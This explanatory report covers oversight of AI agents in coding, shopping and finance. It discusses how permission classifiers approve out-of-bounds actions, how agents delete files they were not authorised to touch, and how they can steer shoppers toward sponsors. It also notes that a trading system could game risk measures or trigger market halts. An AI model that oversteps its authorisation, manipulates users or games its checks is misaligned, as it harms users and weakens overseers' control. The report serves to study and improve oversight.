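Experienced users don't necessarily stop the agent more often overall, because someone who approves each action can also stop it by refusing one. If a turn brings five prompts and the user refuses 3% of prompts, about 14% of turns will include at least one refusal. If that user then switches the prompts off and interrupts 9% of turns, they stop the agent less often than before. The people who reach 750 sessions are also those who liked the product enough to keep using it, and they may give it harder tasks that need more guidance.

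People most often interrupted the agent to supply missing technical information or a correction (32% of interruptions), and another 17% of interruptions came when the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Most interruptions don't seem to be about danger. The agent also stops on its own to ask questions, and on complex tasks it does so more often than people interrupt it. About a third of those stops offer the user a choice between approaches. This resembles plan review, and it lets the user decide when the agent has found a choice to make.

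Stepping in works only if the programmer notices the problem in time. A typical turn lasts about 45 seconds, but in early 2026 the longest 0.1% of turns ran for more than 45 minutes. An engineer at Nuro, a self-driving company, told Vorwerck that he usually has three or four sessions open and checks in when needed. He may see within a few minutes that an agent has misunderstood the task, but an agent can complete a deletion in a second.

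In a sample of almost a million actions by agents built on Anthropic's models, only 0.8% appeared to be irreversible, though a model classified the actions from limited information. Software also suits late intervention unusually well, because programmers can test the result and restore an earlier version. Anthropic warns that the shift may be slower in fields where checking the work takes as much expertise as doing it.

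### What programmers say they do

In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 programmers and other software workers about approving the actions of coding agents. They then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. They recruited participants through professional contacts and online communities, so the participants may hold stronger views than most.

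Of the 107 respondents, 47.7% said they read permission requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them and 20.6% said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that careful approval defeats the purpose of a fast tool, because "every 10 seconds I have to click something". More respondents (69.2%) said they interrupt, redirect or stop the agent while it works, and 52.3% said they check the result at the end.

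Nearly half of these people believe they read requests carefully, while the paid testers blocked fewer than one dangerous command in seven. The groups are different, and people tend to overstate how careful they are. Someone can also read a command carefully without realising what it will do.

Some of the respondents' habits should improve the calibration of their trust. Over three quarters check more closely when the agent asks to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and 63.6% do so when a request is unexpected. About a third pay less attention once the agent has performed reliably. But people also check less when they are in a hurry, which has no bearing on the agent's accuracy. One interviewee with three hours to deliver something described generating the code, testing that it worked and shipping it without reading it.

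Salerno and colleagues conclude that a product that learns from past approvals will turn approvals given out of fatigue into permanent rules if it treats every click as a preference. Someone who has clicked "allow" forty times may want the software to allow that action in future, or may have been tired or running late.

### Who checks the checker

Claude Code now starts in auto mode, in which the classifier replaces most prompts. Actions that only read files usually go ahead without a check, as do edits inside the project folder, which the programmer can review later. Most other actions go to the classifier. It receives the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations, because these could lead it to approve something it shouldn't. If it blocks an action, the agent looks for a safer way to do the job. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude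 Code goes back to prompting the programmer.

*How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) examined five commercial agents and found that users often had to choose between frequent permission prompts and an automatic reviewer that offered little transparency or control. Programmers who choose the reviewer rely on two systems they don't fully understand, the agent and the reviewer.

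The hard part for such a reviewer is judging what the user wants. Anthropic's earlier classifier missed 17% of real cases. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but misclassified the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, a user who says "clean up" has not necessarily agreed to the deletion that follows.

An outside test in November 2026 found the same weakness on a larger scale. In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) gave 128 maintenance tasks to Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Alibaba's Qwen Code. In one task, the user asked the agent to delete old files from some experiments without saying whose. Under the answer key, the agent could delete only the user's own files, but it proposed deleting a colleague's, and its permission checker approved. Across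 the tasks, the three agents' checkers approved between 54% and 93% of the unauthorized actions.

Better models didn't solve the problem, because the checkers lacked the necessary information. In 132 of the 143 out-of-bounds actions, the rule the agent broke appeared neither in the request nor in anything the agent had read. The researchers then added to each request a sentence stating the limits, such as whose files the agent could delete, and had the checkers judge the same actions again.

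| Checker | Wrongly approved, original request | Wrongly approved, limits stated | Wrongly blocked, original request | Wrongly blocked, limits stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

When the agents themselves repeated the tasks with the limits stated, they didn't propose a single out-of-bounds action in 384 attempts.

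These error rates don't apply to everyday use. The tasks come from a deliberately ambiguous benchmark, and Claude Code's figures rest on only 24 out-of-bounds actions. The added sentences came from the answer key, so they were always complete, which a busy user's instructions won't be. But the test explains how the same kind of classifier can catch 89% of dangerous commands in one study and miss more than half of the forbidden ones in another. Anyone can see that a command to wipe a disk is dangerous, but a command to delete a colleague's files looks just like one to delete the user's own. The user who made the request would know whose files they were, but would catch the mistake only if they were still reading the approval prompts.

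People may not want to write such limits down in advance. Yan asked another 35 participants to set standing rules of "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of action. They chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, which postponed the decision until the action came up, and then approved two thirds of the overreach they were asked about. This group blocked about 20 percentage points less overreach than the people who decided on every action. Yan recruited some of the group separately, so the comparison isn't fully randomized.

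A company can't judge an automatic checker by how often it blocks actions. Gusto found at least one block in about 10% of its sessions, which Vorwerck presents as evidence that the classifier is useful. But false alarms alone could produce that figure. If the classifier wrongly blocks 0.4% of harmless actions, as in Anthropic's earlier test, a session with 26 harmless actions has a 10% chance of at least one false alarm.

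Reviewing a sample of approved actions wouldn't help much either. If one command in 1,000 is dangerous and the classifier stops 89% of those, only about one approved command in 9,000 is dangerous, so a random sample of 100 would almost certainly contain none. Planting known mistakes, as suggested earlier for the purchasing agent's reviewers, would work better. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) recommends this for people who oversee agents, and it would suit an automatic checker too, as long as the mistakes include safe actions that nobody asked for.

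## Consumers who let an agent spend their money

A shopper whose agent books the wrong nonrefundable flight may not get the money back, whereas a programmer can often restore a file that a coding agent deleted by mistake. Sellers also want shopping agents to choose their products, and may be willing to pay the agents' providers to favor them.

### One kettle, from request to receipt

Suppose Maya asks an agent to buy a quiet electric kettle for up to $60. The agent finds some listings, compares them, picks one and pays. Two days later Maya has a kettle and a receipt for $52.

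A consumer who has an agent buy her a kettle knows the product, the price and the seller, and she will notice if the kettle is loud, but she doesn't know which sellers the agent left out. According to PYMNTS's *AI Agents Knock. Retailers Decide How Wide to Open the Door* (2026), retailers disagree about how much access to give shopping agents, and Amazon blocks agents from outside companies. The agent may have missed the cheapest kettle because it couldn't access the site that sold it.

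Maya also can't be sure why the agent chose this kettle. The agent may report that the kettle had the best noise rating, but a model's explanation of its own decision needs testing, and the agent may have chosen the kettle because it was listed first on the page. The receipt also doesn't show whether anyone paid the agent's provider to favour this kettle.

How much of this matters depends partly on who runs the agent. Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025), in *The Coasean Singularity?*, distinguish a "bring-your-own" agent, which follows its user from shop to shop, from a "bowling-shoe" agent, which the shop provides. The shop's agent needs no setting up and has better data on the shop's products, but it may steer customers towards whatever the shop prefers to sell. It may also never mention that another shop has the same kettle for $41. An agent that Maya brings herself should be more faithful,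 but shops can slow it down or shut it out. (One of the five authors works for Amazon.)

### Time saved against a worse choice

Nobody uses a shopping agent for the pleasure of watching it compare kettles. Shahidi and colleagues describe two reasons for using one: to make a better decision, or to make a similar or even worse one with much less effort. The buyer's gain from delegating can be written as

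(value of the agent's choice − value of the buyer's own choice) + effort saved − cost of the agent

Suppose Maya would need 40 minutes to choose a kettle and values her time at $15 an hour. Delegating the choice to an agent saves her $10 of time. If the agent is free and picks a kettle worth $4 less to her than the one she would have found, she still gains $6. With a sofa, delegating might save her five hours, worth $75, but get her a sofa worth $150 less to her, so she should choose the sofa herself.

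But Maya can't know about the $4 unless she also does the search herself, which would cost her the $10 she wanted to save. People who delegate to save effort will therefore rarely learn how much quality they gave up.

Shahidi and colleagues expect adoption to depend on how complicated people's preferences are. Someone selling a house mostly wants a high price and a quick sale, while a buyer may care about dozens of things, from the commute to the windows. Small errors in describing them can add up to a bad choice. But they also expect agents to catch on first in markets where people already hire human agents, including property. These predictions conflict for house buyers, because the first implies slow adoption and the second implies early adoption.

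### What people will hand over

So far, people seem more willing to take an agent's advice than to let it pay. *Consumers not ready for AI to make purchases on their behalf* (Gibson, 2026) reports a November survey by Signicat, a digital identity company, in which 65% of European consumers welcomed AI help with tasks such as finding information, but 69% were uncomfortable letting AI make purchases for them. Only 19% would trust it with a small purchase and 8% with an expensive one. When asked what would make them more comfortable with AI opening a financial product for them, 39% chose keeping final approval and 32% chose being able to override the AI at any point.

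The Taiwanese news site 蕃新聞's *歐洲最新調查：近七成消費者拒絕AI代客結帳* (2026) adds that Signicat surveyed 4,050 account holders in nine countries, all of whom had applied for a financial product in the past year. They may be more used to dealing with money online than other Europeans. Signicat sells identity verification, so it benefits if people believe that agents need it.

Two American surveys found a similar gap. In a January 2026 survey of 322 consumers, Gartner (2026) found that at most 11% would let AI make the purchase decision in any category, even household supplies, though 31% would let it narrow down their options for those supplies. Bacudo (2026), in *Visa survey finds trust gap in AI-powered payments*, reports that 72% of 2,065 consumers had used an AI assistant, but only 23% trusted generative AI to handle payments. When the question named Visa as the company managing the payment, 61% would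 trust it. Visa paid for the survey, but the difference between 23% and 61% is plausible if people mainly fear fraud, since a card company can protect Maya's $52 without improving the agent's choice of kettle.

The advertising agency Croud got a very different result in its survey, where 69% of Americans were open to AI buying things for them, according to MediaPost's *Study* (2026). Being open to this is a weaker commitment than being comfortable with it today, so the same person could easily give both answers. Croud also found that 39% of AI users check the AI's recommendations against four or more sources before buying, which presumably takes up much of the time the AI saved.

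Figures on actual use are harder to find. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026) cites an estimate that roughly 23% of consumers made an AI-assisted purchase in December 2025. That includes people who asked for advice but paid themselves, so the share who let an agent pay was probably much smaller. Products that let an agent pay are still new. OpenAI shelved checkout inside ChatGPT in early 2026 and launched ChatGPT Wallet in November. Wagman (2026) notes in *Your AI agent has a wallet. Who answers for its decisions?* that the user must still approve every purchase. Many survey respondents were therefore giving opinions about something they had never tried.

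In *Assistant or Actor?*, Pochampally, An and Chen (2026) had 20 computer science students do five everyday tasks with OpenClaw, an agent that can handle files and send messages. None of the tasks was a purchase. After each task, the students rated the agent on scales from 1 to 5. Their trust fell most, to 3.10, when the agent sent an email to a professor, and their wish for it to ask first rose to 4.65. Checking an assignment before submission had higher stakes but didn't produce the same reaction.

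Pochampally and colleagues use "delegation regret" to describe students' dissatisfaction that the agent had acted without first showing them what it was about to do, even when they rated the result a success. The researchers suggest that people withdraw trust when an agent's actions are irreversible and visible to others. With 20 students and only one such task, the study can't separate the effects of irreversibility and visibility from each other or from the awkwardness of emailing a professor. If the researchers are right, people should accept an agent that buys a returnable kettle long before one that books a nonrefundable flight. A shop could test this by offering free returns on a random half of its agent's purchases.

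### How agents choose in simulated markets

Maya's caution would be misplaced if agents reliably chose well. Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Magentic Marketplace*, tested this in a simulated market built largely by Microsoft researchers. Agents acting for customers dealt with agents acting for restaurants or building contractors, and the larger version had 100 customers and 300 businesses. A customer's agent could search, ask questions, receive proposals and pay. The researchers scored each purchase with the formula

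utility = (value × fit) − price

The value was twice the average price of what the customer wanted. The fit was 1 if the business met every requirement and 0 otherwise.

For example, one customer wanted crispy flautas at a restaurant with outdoor seating and live music. If the dish costs $11 on average, it is worth $22 to her. Buying it for $10 at a restaurant with both amenities gives her a utility of $12. Buying it for $9 at one without music gives her −$9, because the meal is worth nothing to her without both amenities. An agent that looks only for the lowest price can therefore easily do harm.

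When agents received the three best-matching businesses, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible result. The commercial models still did better than a strategy of choosing the cheapest business with the right items, regardless of amenities, when they had to search for businesses themselves.

Customers' total utility fell when their agents had more search results to choose from. Increasing the number of results from three to 100 reduced it by 4% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 and 65% with Claude Sonnet 4. GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning, which probably hurt its performance. Most models contacted only a small fraction of the businesses on a long list. Gemini 2.5 Flash contacted all of them, but contacting more businesses wasn't associated with better results.

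Bansal and colleagues think this happened partly because every model strongly favoured the first proposal it received, which gave speed a 10- to 30-fold advantage over quality. A longer list contains more unsuitable businesses, and if one of them replies first, the agent may accept its offer.

The agents in the simulation could have considered many more options than a person would, but they mostly didn't. This conflicts with a common hope about shopping agents. Shahidi and colleagues, for example, argue that a sophisticated agent could consider every option and would probably resist advertising that carries no information. The models in the simulation are all more than a year old, and newer ones may handle long lists better.

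Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025), in *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, studied the choice more closely by building a mock online shop called ACES, where a model that can read images of web pages picks a product. They varied the listings at random to isolate the effect of each feature, such as a product's position on the page. According to the summary in *AI-Mediation in Retail Markets* (2026), agents responded systematically to prices, ratings, reviews, positions and the shop's endorsements, and different models chose quite differently. Maya could type the same request next month and get a different kettle because her provider had switched models.

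A newer study, *A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026), measures in money how much a seller gains from cues such as endorsements. Suppose two identical kettles cost $50, and one has a badge saying "experts' choice". The researchers would raise the price of the kettle with the badge until the agent picks each kettle half the time. If that happens at $56, the badge affects the agent's choices as much as a $6 discount would.

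If the researchers kept swapping the kettles' positions, an agent that always picks whatever comes first would choose each kettle half the time. The paper controls for position because this bias can look like indifference between the kettles, even though the agent has ignored both.

If experts tested the kettles, $6 may be a fair price for what they learned, but following the badge is a mistake if the seller made it up. Bansal and colleagues tested such tactics, including false Michelin credentials and invented customer reviews, and found vulnerabilities across models.

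### Who else the agent works for

The agent's provider may also have reasons to favour a seller. Shahidi and colleagues expect that agents could become free services supported by advertising, as search engines did. *Principal-Agent Dynamics and Digital (Platform) Economics in the Age of Agentic AI* (Stocker and Lehr, 2025) uses the term "shadow principals" for advertisers, model developers and others with a hidden influence on the agent. Stocker and Lehr point out that users who don't know about this influence can't counter it, and that users who have come to trust a good agent are more exposed if the agent changes.

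Wagman reports that OpenAI takes no cut of ChatGPT Wallet purchases at launch, but warns that business models change. Financial advisers faced a similar conflict of interest, and regulators required them to disclose payments and act in their clients' best interests. Wagman proposes similar duties for shopping agents and independent checks on compliance.

An agent can influence a buyer just by talking. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026), by Salvi and co-authors, reports two experiments in which 2,012 people chose eBooks. The researchers randomly designated some books as sponsored. People chose these books substantially more often when an AI actively promoted them in conversation than when they were only placed prominently in search results.

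Afterwards, participants could keep their book or exchange it for $1, and the persuaded group didn't value their books significantly less by this measure. This is somewhat reassuring, but the test would miss a good deal of harm, because someone who gets $3 of enjoyment from their book would still refuse the $1 even if another book would have given them $8 of enjoyment.

*Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* examines how an agent could influence shoppers through its choice of questions, which would be even harder to notice. Suppose a sponsor's kettle is the only one that keeps water warm. An agent that asks Maya whether she would like that feature, but never asks how much noise bothers her, can lead her to the sponsor's kettle without saying anything false. The paper used simulated shoppers, so it shows that this could work but not how often it would work on real people.

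### Faults that one purchase can't show

Some of these faults would be obvious when Maya opened the parcel, while others would stay hidden for years.

| Fault | Could Maya notice it from one purchase? | How someone could detect it |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong or broken product | Yes | Open the parcel |
| Price above her limit | Yes | Read the receipt |
| Better offer elsewhere | Only by repeating the search | Compare the purchase with a wider search |
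| Preference for the first listing or reply | No | Repeat the request with the order changed |
| Preference for sponsors' products | No | Compare many purchases with and without sponsorship |

Suppose a fair agent would choose sponsored products for 20% of Maya's purchases, but her agent chooses them for 30%. Even if she knew the 20% figure, she would need to record about 140 purchases to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. At one purchase a week, this would take more than two and a half years, and her provider would probably have changed the model several times by then.

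If each steered purchase costs her an extra $3, she loses about $16 a year. That is too little to complain about, but ten million customers like her would lose about $160 million a year. The provider could find the pattern in its own data in an afternoon, but it may be earning money from the steering.

### When every buyer has an agent

Delegation can also cause congestion, but only when many people use agents. In a simulation by Imas and Krishnan, congestion from universal adoption cut welfare by 88% until they introduced prices.

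A hypothetical example shows how congestion can do so much damage. Each day, 50 households in a town need a plumber, and ten plumbers serve them. If each household phones two plumbers for a quote, each plumber gets ten requests. At six minutes per request, that takes an hour a day. If the households use agents, which can ask all ten plumbers with no extra effort, each plumber gets 50 requests and spends five hours a day on quotes, leaving much less time for repairs.

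Each household is still right to have its agent ask every plumber, because one household's extra requests add little to the plumbers' work. The household will also see ten quotes instead of two and may conclude that the agent has been a great success. If each quote cost 50 cents, households would ask for another only if they expected it to save them more than that, and someone with a burst pipe could still pay to ask everyone.

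Shahidi and colleagues describe the same problem in hiring, where AI makes it easy to send tailored applications and employers struggle to find good candidates among them. As an early example of a price, they cite the internet company Cloudflare, which lets websites charge automated visitors for each page they collect.

Plumbers could also use agents to write their quotes, which would save them those five hours. That would solve the problem where time to answer requests is scarce, but not where repairs or Saturday night restaurant tables are scarce.

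### What a signed mandate proves

Companies have made more progress on recording what a buyer authorised. Fortune's *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (2026) illustrates the problem with a user who tells an agent to find a shirt for less than $30 but not to buy it. The agent buys one anyway. The retailer's records show an order from the user's account, the agent provider's show the instruction not to buy, and the payment service's show the charge. All three may be accurate, but nothing in them connects the charge to the instruction.

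This can happen when the user gave the agent access to a shop weeks earlier. The access is still valid, so the shop accepts today's order. Only the agent's provider has a record of today's instruction.

Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) is meant to connect these records. Bansal and colleagues report that Google developed it with more than 60 organisations, including Mastercard and PayPal. It relies on mandates, which record what an agent may do for its user. In the version Google announced in September 2025, a user who is present for the purchase signs the final cart, while one who won't be present signs the instruction in advance, with limits such as a maximum price. The agent can then complete a purchase within those limits.

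The signature is cryptographic, so anyone with the right public key can check who signed the mandate and whether someone has altered it since. If Maya signed a mandate for a kettle up to $60, she can't later deny having authorised a $52 kettle, and the agent's provider can't pretend that she authorised one for $90.

The signature can't show that the kettle was a good choice. Wagman points out that it doesn't prove the agent understood the user's preferences, acted in the user's interest or was free of outside incentives. Of the faults in the table above, a valid mandate rules out only a price over the limit and, if the mandate described the product closely enough, the wrong product.

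Mistakes can also happen before the user signs, when a request such as "find me a quiet kettle" is turned into limits that a computer can check. Fortune describes a system in which the user sees and approves these limits before the agent starts. This helps if users read them, but people who sign several sets a day may develop the approval fatigue that programmers have.

In July 2026, US Senator Mark Warner introduced the AI AGENT Act, which would generally require agents acting for users to keep real-time records of their actions. It would also direct NIST, the US standards agency, to identify or develop standards for verifying that a user authorized an agent. As Fortune notes, the bill would not expressly require different companies' records to fit together, which was the problem with the shirt.

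### A holiday that stayed within budget

Wagman's main example is a family that asks an agent to plan a holiday for up to $5,000. The agent books nonrefundable flights for the wrong weekend and a hotel 40 minutes from the beach. It also accepts an offer without checked bags from the airline's own agent. The family had authorised the spending, and every company delivered what the agent ordered.

To see who might owe what, suppose the flights cost $1,900, the hotel costs $2,300, and the family will have to pay another $280 for bags. The total is $4,480, well within the limit.

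- **The flights.** If the signed mandate included the dates, the family can prove that the agent broke it. If the family mentioned the dates only in conversation, the provider has a record of them but the airline never saw it. The airline sold exactly the seats that the agent ordered, so the family's complaint is really against the provider.
- **The hotel.** The mandate might say "near the beach". Someone would have to decide whether a 40-minute trip counts as near, and the signature doesn't help with that.
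- **The bags.** Nobody set a limit on bags because nobody thought about them. If the offer cut the fare by $80, the agent saved $80 and cost the family $280. The records would prove that the agent accepted the offer, but they contain nothing about what the family would have wanted.

More detailed mandates would help with the flights and the hotel, but a rule about when to ask is more useful than a longer list for what the family forgot. Wagman suggests "nothing nonrefundable without asking me". Under that rule, the agent would have asked the family about the flights before they lost $1,900, even if their mandate had left out the dates.

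OpenAI's terms leave delivery and returns to the merchant and preserve the usual card protections, which suit cases such as a parcel that never arrives. According to Wagman, those protections may also help in some cases where an agent shows poor judgement, but no rule clearly determines whether the user, the agent's provider, the merchant, the platform that ranked the options or the payment company bears the loss. If none of the others agrees to pay, the loss stays with the user.

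Wagman suggests deciding in advance that each loss falls on whoever could have prevented it most cheaply. When an agent books a ticket for the wrong weekend, that is probably the agent's provider, whose software could have compared the ticket with the conversation. The payment company could hardly have known about the mistake. Card companies once used a similar rule to speed up adoption of chip cards, making whichever party hadn't adopted the chip pay for certain kinds of fraud.

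### Why the law's usual remedies fit badly

If a human travel agent had booked the wrong weekend, the family could complain, refuse to pay the commission or sue. Kolt (2026) argues in *Governing AI Agents* that the traditional tools for controlling agents work poorly on software, and considers three of them.

Commissions and bonuses fail because software doesn't pursue wealth of its own, which is also why a share of the savings wouldn't motivate the charging agent. Developers could try to make software pursue it, but that would create the conflict of interest that agency law exists to prevent. Often the software lacks competence rather than motivation.

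As described earlier, people have limited time and understanding for monitoring agents, and AI monitors may have the same weaknesses as the agents they monitor. Enforcement is difficult because fines, prison and disgrace don't deter software by default. Users can stop using an agent, but doing so doesn't recover the $1,900.

Kolt also warns against simply applying the law on human agents to AI. That law tends to hold principals liable according to how much control they have over the agent, so companies could reduce their liability by controlling their AI agents less. Kolt would instead consider who was able to prevent the harm and who has the resources to put it right, which would often make the provider liable rather than the family.

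The best reply to Kolt's doubts about incentives and enforcement is that the law can fine the company that built the agent, and companies care about money and reputation. Kolt's article cites other scholars who make this point, and its own liability proposal depends on it. Kolt acknowledges that AI agents are also easier to investigate than people in some ways. They can keep detailed records, and researchers can run experiments on them that would be impossible with a human. A regulator could submit the family's request 10,000 times, with and without a payment from a hotel chain, and count how often the agent chose that chain.

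This reply seems right about incentives if someone outside the company can run such tests. Kolt notes that outsiders have limited information about how leading companies design and test their agents. Without more information, a fine for steering is a weak threat, because the customers who lose $16 a year will never know they have anything to report.

Another difficulty, according to Kolt, is that agency law usually limits liability to foreseeable harm, while AI agents are unpredictable. But after a million bookings, a provider can know how often its agent books the wrong weekend without predicting which families will be affected. If the error affects, say, one family in 500 and the average loss is $1,900, the expected loss is $3.80 per booking, which the provider could add to its price or pay to an insurer.

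## Financial firms and trading systems nobody can fully explain

A company that sells a million bookings can learn from its records how often its agent makes a mistake. A trading firm can learn less from its records, because other traders respond to what its system does, and the system may respond to them in turn.

The Princeton economist Markus Brunnermeier (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Brave New World in Finance*, considers what could happen to markets if AI understood people better than people understood the AI. He wrote the paper for central bankers who met in August at Jackson Hole, Wyoming. He presents an adverse scenario, not a forecast, and thinks the benefits of AI in finance, such as cheap personal advice and better fraud detection, likely outweigh the risks.

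### When a missing explanation doesn't matter

Brunnermeier defines understanding relative to a question. People understand something if no further correct detail would change the answer that their picture of it gives. The question has to specify how precise the answer must be and which changes in circumstances it must survive. Let a(M, i) be the answer that model M gives after change i, and let M′ be any correct but more detailed version of M. Then M counts as understanding if, for every M′ and every i,

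|a(M, i) − a(M′, i)| ≤ ε

where ε is the largest difference that would still count as the same answer.

Aspirin passes this test. Companies sold it from 1899, and doctors learned its effects from observation and statistics. The pharmacologist John Vane didn't explain how it works until 1971, and his explanation didn't change how doctors prescribed it. So a doctor in 1950 understood aspirin well enough to treat a headache without knowing how it worked.

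Another of Brunnermeier's examples fails the test. Developers train a trading system on decades of falling interest rates, rewarding it for high returns at low risk. Long-term bonds gained value throughout that period, so the system may have just learned to hold them. While rates keep falling, an owner who thinks the system is good at picking investments will make the same forecasts as one who knows it always holds long-term bonds. But if rates rise by two percentage points, bonds that lose 8% of their value for each point will lose about 16%. The detail the first owner is missing now changes the forecast, so that owner never understood the system for questions involving a rise in rates.

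By this standard, a firm can never prove that it understands its trading system, only discover that it didn't, because the next detail might change the answer. Brunnermeier acknowledges this.

### AlphaGo's move 37

Understanding is asymmetric when one party can anticipate the other's responses, but the other systematically misreads the first, even using the best picture available to it. In Brunnermeier's scenario, one party's way of deciding cannot be translated into the other's concepts. Under ordinary asymmetric information, by contrast, two bond traders may disagree about whether the central bank will raise rates because one has better data. Both know what a rate rise is, so sharing the data would remove much of the disagreement.

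His main example comes from the board game Go. In March 2016, DeepMind's program AlphaGo played the Korean champion Lee Sedol. Its 37th move in the second game was so unusual that professional commentators first took it for a mistake, but it helped AlphaGo win. The asymmetry disappeared once the commentators understood the move's logic.

An opaque system doesn't necessarily understand more than its opponent. A program that moved at random would also baffle the commentators, and two trading systems can be equally unable to predict each other.

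Move 37 fits the definition imperfectly. It shows that AlphaGo understood Go better than the experts did, but the definition requires it to anticipate its opponent, and two games later Lee won with a move that AlphaGo handled badly. Brunnermeier makes a better argument for finance. Models can learn from a central bank's speeches, minutes and past decisions, while the bank can't tell why a trading network makes its trades. He adds that people still have local and unwritten knowledge that the training data may lack. Asymmetric understanding is therefore plausible in markets, but nobody has yet measured it there.

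### Why a good record works for a drug

Brunnermeier calls a drug "stable, non-strategic, and bounded". An aspirin tablet will work the same way next year, it can't falsify its own trial, and a limited number of tests can cover what it does. People can therefore rely on the test results without knowing how the drug works. A broad index fund is similar. But an AI trading system may change with every update, learn to do well on whatever measure its supervisors use, and start doing new things as it becomes more capable.

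A common measure of risk is value-at-risk, the loss that a portfolio should exceed only rarely, for instance in 5% of months. Suppose that each month a system has a 99% chance of making $1 million and a 1% chance of losing $150 million. It loses about half a million dollars a month on average. Yet its value-at-risk at the 5% level shows no loss, and it has a 79% chance of making a profit every month for its first two years. Training that rewards high returns and low value-at-risk could lead a system to such trades without any intention to deceive.

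Brunnermeier therefore wants approval of AI financial products to be provisional. Regulators would test each new version, keep monitoring it after release and be able to withdraw it.

### Four differences from a human agent

Brunnermeier contrasts AI agents with the human agents of standard economic theory in four ways.

| | Human agent | AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| What the principal can't see | Effort or private information | The decision rule itself |
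| Why the agent may act badly | Its interests differ, so it may shirk | Its designers specified its goal incompletely |
| What an audit provides | Evidence that the principal can interpret | Records that the principal may not be able to interpret |
| What the agent's own account is worth | A well-designed contract can make honesty pay | No contract gives it a reason to be honest |

The difference in audits matters most for monitoring. Suppose 1% of a trading desk's trades are bad, and an auditor investigates any trade that looks odd. Suppose also that with human traders, 60% of bad trades look odd, and so do 5% of good ones. An odd-looking trade then has an 11% chance of being bad, so it is worth investigating.

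Now suppose the desk adopts a system and 40% of its good trades look odd, as move 37 did. The chance that an odd-looking trade is bad falls to 1.5%, barely more than for a trade picked at random. The auditor has the same access as before and many more trades to question, but can learn almost nothing about whether a trade is bad from how odd it looks. The auditor can still find out whether the system stayed within its limits and paid the market price.

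The contrast over the agent's own account seems too strong. In the tests by Mayne and colleagues described earlier, models' explanations helped observers predict the models' answers, though far from perfectly. The other contrasts may also be too generous to people. Raghuram Rajan, in *Discussion of Brunnermeier's "Artificial Intelligence and the Brave New World in Finance"*, asks whether humans are really less prone to misalignment and easier to explain. Brunnermeier himself mentions Nick Leeson, the trader whose hidden losses destroyed Barings Bank in 1995. Leeson's managers didn't notice the losses, even though they shared all his concepts.

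### Separate markets with a human fallback

Suppose a share price falls by 10% in a minute. A dealer who thinks a pension fund sold only because it needed cash will buy, which steadies the price, but one who can't tell whether AI systems are reacting to something real or to each other will probably wait. Brunnermeier expects this reluctance to make markets more erratic.

His main remedy is to divide the market into one venue for slow, simple orders and another for fast AI trading. If the AI venue breaks down, people can keep trading in the slow one. This would make trading less efficient in normal times, but it would also help human traders keep their skills. But large investors may prefer the fast venue whenever it is cheaper, which would leave the slow one nearly empty. Traders in the slow venue would also watch prices in the fast one, so a panic could spread between them.

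Brunnermeier thinks circuit breakers and kill switches are partly an illusion. A circuit breaker halts trading after a large price move and gives people time to work out what happened. But an AI system could learn to trigger a halt to freeze out a rival, or to position itself for when trading resumes.

A kill switch stops all AI trading, possibly halfway through a transaction. For instance, a system might buy $100 million of shares and be due to sell $100 million of futures a moment later as a hedge. If someone flips the switch in between, a 3% fall in the market costs the firm $3 million. If AI systems also do most of the market's buying and selling, people may be unable to take over from them. A separate human market would make the switch more credible because essential trading could move there.

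Another option is to require a person to authorise large trades. Brunnermeier warns that people asked to approve too many will do so automatically, as programmers do with commands. Even an attentive person can't judge a trade that nobody can explain, so the requirement would give the firm someone to blame but no more control.

He also proposes that no AI model or AI-based financial product reach the public until its supervisor has a more capable model. This could help the supervisor find faults, but the supervisor would then depend on a system it doesn't fully understand either. Using many AI checkers doesn't solve the problem if they share a base model, because they will tend to make the same mistakes.

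Brunnermeier recommends that central banks use simple, strict rules, because a detailed rule gives a better-informed opponent more to exploit. Central banks have often been deliberately vague about whether they would rescue a failing bank, to discourage banks from counting on it. If AI can infer the hidden rule from past decisions, vagueness stops working, and only genuine randomness within announced bounds remains unpredictable. A central bank might announce that it will lend between 70% and 90% of the value of a bank's collateral, then pick the exact figure at random.

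Saphir, who covered the meeting for Reuters, reports that central bankers found the paper useful for framing the issue but were more concerned with AI's near-term effects. Rajan thinks more experience and debate are needed before policy changes.

### Limits that need no reasons

Rajan points out that finance already deals with unexplained decisions through capital, collateral and margins. If a fund borrows $90 million from its broker to buy $100 million of shares, the fund bears the first $10 million of losses, so the broker doesn't need to know why the fund wants the shares. This works as long as the broker can sell the shares before the losses exceed $10 million. If the shares suddenly fall by 15% and the fund has no other money, the broker loses $5 million.

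Simple contracts can also protect a principal against actions the principal has never thought of. Carroll (2015), in *Robustness and Linear Contracts*, considers a principal who knows only some of the agent's possible actions and judges each contract by its worst possible result. Suppose the agent receives one third of the output, and an action the principal knows about would earn the agent 400 on average. The agent will choose a different action only if that action would earn the agent at least 400 on average. The principal's share is always twice the agent's, so the principal gets at least 800 on average.

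A bonus gives much weaker protection. Suppose the known action costs the agent nothing and produces either 2,400 or zero with equal probability. A bonus of 800 for any output of at least 1,000 also gives the agent 400 on average and the principal 800. But the agent may discover another free action, which produces exactly 1,000 with a 51% chance and otherwise zero. The agent would choose this action because it pays 408 on average, and the principal's average would fall to 102. With the one-third share, the new action would earn the agent only 170 on average, so the agent wouldn't choose it.

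Carroll proved that, under the model's assumptions, no other contract offers a better guarantee than the best fixed share. *Randomization is Optimal in the Robust Principal-Agent Problem* (Kambhampati, 2022) later showed that a principal can often get a better guarantee by choosing at random among fixed-share contracts.

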